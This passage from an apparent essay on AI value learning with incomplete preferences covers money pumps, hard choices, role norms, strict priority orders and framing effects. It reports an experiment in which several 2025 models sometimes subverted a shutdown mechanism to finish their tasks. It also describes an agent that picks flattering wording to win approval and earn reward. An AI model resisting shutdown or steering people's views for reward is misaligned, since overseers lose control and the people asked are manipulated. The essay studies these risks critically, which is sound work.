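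Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains the best objection. Once the agent has exchanged x+ for y, x+ is no longer available, and having given it up is a sunk cost. Two agents with the same preferences could both hold y and have the same option to exchange it for x, even if only one of them used to hold x+. Gustafsson argues that only the options still available should guide the choice, so the agent that used to hold x+ has no reason to treat the exchange differently from the other agent.

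An agent without memory could, as a precaution, refuse to exchange x+ for y whenever a move to x might follow. Gustafsson shows that this doesn't always help. Suppose the agent holds (3.2, 1.2) and knows it will receive up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing all four leaves it with what it has. The table gives the reasoning, working backwards from the last offer.

| Offer | Result of accepting | What a cautious agent does |
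|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.8, 2.8) | May accept or refuse, because this is incomparable with (3.2, 1.2) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | Accepts, because refusing could lead to (0.8, 2.8) and to nothing it prefers to (1, 3) |
| 2 | (2.8, 0.8) | May accept or refuse, because refusing leads to (1, 3), which is incomparable |
| 1 | (3, 1) | Accepts, because refusing could lead to (2.8, 0.8) and to nothing it prefers to (3, 1) |

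The agent therefore accepts the first offer and ends up with (3, 1), although it could have kept (3.2, 1.2) by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. An agent that remembers what it turned down avoids this loss, because by the fourth offer it has refused (1, 3) and so won't accept (0.8, 2.8). The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may take past options into account when it chooses.

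The sunk-cost objection has less force for someone building a value-learning agent than it does in a theory of rationality. The user loses out if the agent trades her down to x, however good its reasons at each step, and completing her preferences would mean inventing a ranking she doesn't have. But if a new agent takes over, the memory rule protects her only if that agent has a record of the options the old one gave up.

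A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worried that Petersen's agent behaves as if its preferences were complete from its first choice onwards. After moving to y, it refuses x just as it would if it preferred y. Petersen answers that a choice doesn't show what else was permissible. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water. His proofs also limit how far the agent's preferences can in effect become complete when it meets options it had not foreseen. Developers who study such an agent's behaviour, and other agents that learn from it, should therefore not treat every choice as evidence of a preference.

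### Extending a person's values

The memory rule prevents some losses, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should make the teddies. Armstrong proposes that an agent should learn to extend values to new situations as people do. He admits that people's conclusions about unfamiliar cases can depend on accidents, such as how they first heard about the case, but he thinks these conclusions are rarely disastrous. For example, hardly anyone would conclude that the company's AI system should hack the stock ticker to display a higher price.

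An agent could guide this process with meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should be formed, extended or reconciled. Suppose a shareholder has no view about the teddies but wants to give equal treatment to all beings with the same capacity for suffering. If the agent can find out how much the teddies can suffer, her meta-preference may settle how to treat them.

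Meta-preferences can also conflict or be missing. The same shareholder may want to trust her strong reactions to particular cases, and she may be disgusted by the use of human brain tissue. If the agent applies the principle about suffering first, it may treat her disgust as a prejudice to correct, but if it starts from her disgust, it may treat the teddies as an exception to the principle. If she has no preference about which should come first, the agent has only replaced one undefined preference with another. Developers could limit the damage by trying several orders and having the agent act on a result only when every order produces it.

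### Commitment in hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", and she calls a choice between such options a hard choice. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines should recognize hard choices and pass them to a human. She distinguishes hard choices, such as whether to become a physician or an architect, from cases of uncertainty, vagueness and true incomparability. She thinks the options themselves never permit flipping a coin in a hard choice, but that nothing about them rules it out in the other cases.

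According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang believes that people resolve hard choices by committing or drifting. When a woman commits to a man, she puts herself behind the relationship, which makes him the best partner for her. If she chooses him by drifting instead, he remains on a par with the others she might have chosen. On this view, a commitment creates a new reason, and no machine can make the commitment for her.

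If she commits to free time, the agent can rank y above x from then on. If she only drifts into y, the agent should record where she works but no new preference. The two cases look the same on the day she takes the job, so the agent would have to ask her which it was, or wait to see whether she later remains open to offers like x.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out that parity isn't transitive, which they consider an extra challenge for robots. For example, x can be on a par with y, and y with x+, even though x+ is better than x. A program therefore can't conclude that two options are on a par just because each is on a par with a third.

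Wang (2025) goes further in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* and argues that agents built to optimize several objectives can't identify incommensurable options at all. One reason to take this seriously is that a choice can be easy even when neither option is better on every criterion. For example, almost everyone would choose a job scored (10, 1) over one scored (1, 1.1), though the first is slightly worse on the second criterion. A rule that only checks whether one option beats the other on both criteria treats this pair the same as x and y.

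Wang also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. An agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't wait for a person to commit to an option in each hard case. And some choices aren't one person's to settle. A shareholder can settle her choice of career by committing to one, but her commitment to owning a teddy doesn't answer the public's objections or make the teddy's suffering acceptable, if it can suffer.

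In an interview with Cherwell, Chang accepts that the change would be expensive but calls it necessary for alignment (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). She leads a project on the idea with a grant from UKRI, Britain's public research funder (*The Parity Model*, Oxford Faculty of Law). Until such a system exists, nobody can test how often it would mistake an easy choice for a hard one, or the reverse.

### Roles and ranked instructions

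Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences. They propose that it should follow norms suited to its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A human chief executive doesn't need to know every shareholder's view of a proposal to know that some actions require a vote. An AI system following a similar norm would have stopped before sacrificing the company, even if the shareholders had no view about teddies.

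With this approach, people can agree on a procedure even if they disagree about the underlying values or haven't formed them yet. But existing norms don't cover every case. The norms for chief executives developed around ordinary products, and the system in the story breaks no law. Someone would have to decide whether the rules for medical research, animal welfare or toys should apply to the teddies. That is the original question again, although a regulator or an ethics committee may be better placed than the agent to answer it.

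Language-model developers already use a simple norm of this kind for conflicting instructions. They typically intend the system prompt, which contains a deployment's standing instructions, to take precedence over what the user writes. Benavoli and colleagues recommend making such priorities strict. They give each option a list of scores and compare options on the first score, moving to the next only to break a tie. For example, the first score could record whether the agent obeys an instruction to shut down, and the second how well it does its task.

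With a strict order, the shutdown instruction outweighs any number of tasks, and the agent can still compare tasks when obedience is equal. A large bonus for obedience doesn't guarantee this. If obeying is worth 25 points and each unfinished task 10, disobeying scores higher once there are three tasks left. An infinite bonus also fails, because good and bad ways of doing a task would both have infinite value and the agent couldn't tell them apart.

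Writing down a priority doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and others in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models tested were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

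Strict priorities also work badly for vague or uncertain goals. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that puts "do not kill" above everything else could never drive to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think that shutdown suits the method better because the instruction is clear and because people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. A priority order also does not resolve conflicts between principles of equal rank, as respect for a user's choices and protection of her health might be in the earlier fasting example. In such cases the model still needs one of the other approaches, or a person to revise the document.

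### Dividing influence among moral views

When several moral views conflict, a designer could give each some influence over the decision. Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas produced two main rankings, one favouring children (59 per cent) and the other favouring high-status people such as doctors (26 per cent). If the agent always follows the ranking with the most weight, the second has no effect when the two disagree. If the agent instead picks a ranking at random in proportion to the weights, the second decides about a quarter of cases, but chance then determines whom the agent saves.

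Adding up weighted scores avoids the lottery but requires a common scale. Suppose the first ranking, with weight 0.59, puts the child ahead by 1 point, the second, with weight 0.26, puts the doctor ahead by 1 point, and the third is neutral. The child wins by 0.59 − 0.26 = 0.33. If the designer triples the scores in the second ranking, the doctor wins by 0.78 − 0.59 = 0.19. Tripling the scores doesn't change the order of the options in that ranking, so the designer can't use the order to tell which scale is right. In models like Bradley-Terry, the size of a score reflects how consistently people choose, and people can be perfectly consistent even about trivial matters.

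Another possibility is to give each view a fixed number of votes to use over many decisions. A minority could then save its votes for the questions it cares about most, and nobody would have to compare scores between views. This could suit a public service that makes many similar decisions, but it is less suitable for a single, irreversible one, such as whether to create the first teddy.

All these methods also need weights. For a divided population, the designer can weight each view by the number of people who hold it, although that lets a majority decide how much the minority matters. A single person who is torn about the teddies may have no settled weights to report. The agent could estimate weights from her forced choices, but it would then be treating the variation that Benavoli and colleagues describe as a precise moral view that she never held.

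### When the question shapes the answer

Most of these approaches involve asking someone a question, and the question can create the preference it seems to reveal. The usual principle is that a rational person's preferences shouldn't depend on how the options are described. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) points out that this principle assumes the person's preferences are complete. If they aren't, it may be rational to answer differently under different descriptions. The agent then can't correct for the wording, because there is no underlying answer to recover.

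An agent that chooses the wording may learn to exploit this. Suppose 80 per cent of shareholders would approve of the teddies if the agent called them "companions", and 20 per cent if it called them "products of human brain tissue". If the agent earns 10 points when a shareholder approves of the outcome and loses 10 when she doesn't, the first description earns it 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average and the second −6, so it will choose the first. It can do this without lying, and the shareholders who approve may be sincere.

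The influence can continue after the decision. A teddy that listens sympathetically and runs its owner's online accounts could easily make her glad she has it. If developers reward the system for her satisfaction a year later, they partly reward it for changing her views. They can't use her earlier views as the standard instead, because she had none about the teddies.

Forbidding all influence would go too far. Learning that the teddies feel pain might also change a shareholder's mind, and most people would want to know. It is easier to prevent the agent from choosing whichever influence benefits it. Someone with no stake in the answer could write the questions before the agent has a plan that depends on them, and the agent's reward could exclude approval that its own wording produced.

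Developers can also ask the same question using different descriptions, just as they swap the order of options to test for contradictions. If a shareholder approves of "companions" but objects when the same things are called "products of human brain tissue", averaging her answers would make her look indifferent. The agent should instead record her preference as unsettled and, if it must act before she decides, choose an action she can undo.
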